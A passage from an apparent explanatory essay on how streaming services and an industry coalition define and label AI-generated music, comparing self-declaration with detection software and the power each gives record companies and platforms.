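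One defence of the coalition is that a shared vocabulary has to come before enforcement. Hypebot called the July proposal one of the industry's most coordinated attempts to establish "a common language" for AI recordings. A distributor can't fairly punish a musician for failing to declare "a material portion" of AI if neither of them knows how much that is. It also can't easily collect a single declaration that works for every service while Apple asks about a material portion, YouTube about what is primarily AI-made and Tidal about what is wholly AI-made.

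This reply works well for recordings that mix human and AI work, where detectors are weakest and an honest musician may only need to know which label to choose. The coalition's definitions don't yet settle borderline cases such as the AI piano part, but shared definitions that people can improve are more useful than five unrelated sets of rules.

The songs in the leaked study are unlabelled because detection tools miss them, their metadata doesn't declare the use of AI, or services are slow to act on what they know. A lack of shared definitions doesn't explain the missing labels, because a fully AI-generated track counts as AI under every definition that the services or the coalition have used. Nobody needed new terms to label Sienna Rose, and Deezer had begun tagging fully AI-generated tracks a year before the coalition published its definitions.

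Water & Music's *Who’s responsible for labeling AI music?* treats disputes over labelling as a "proxy war" over control, value and what qualifies as music on commercial platforms. This interpretation, drawn from interviews and press releases, may make the parties sound more calculating than they are. But the choice between self-declaration and detection does shift power. Under self-declaration, record companies and distributors decide how to describe their recordings, and services can blame them for mistakes. If services use detection software instead, they make the decision, and a musician who disagrees has to persuade a company whose software she can't inspect.
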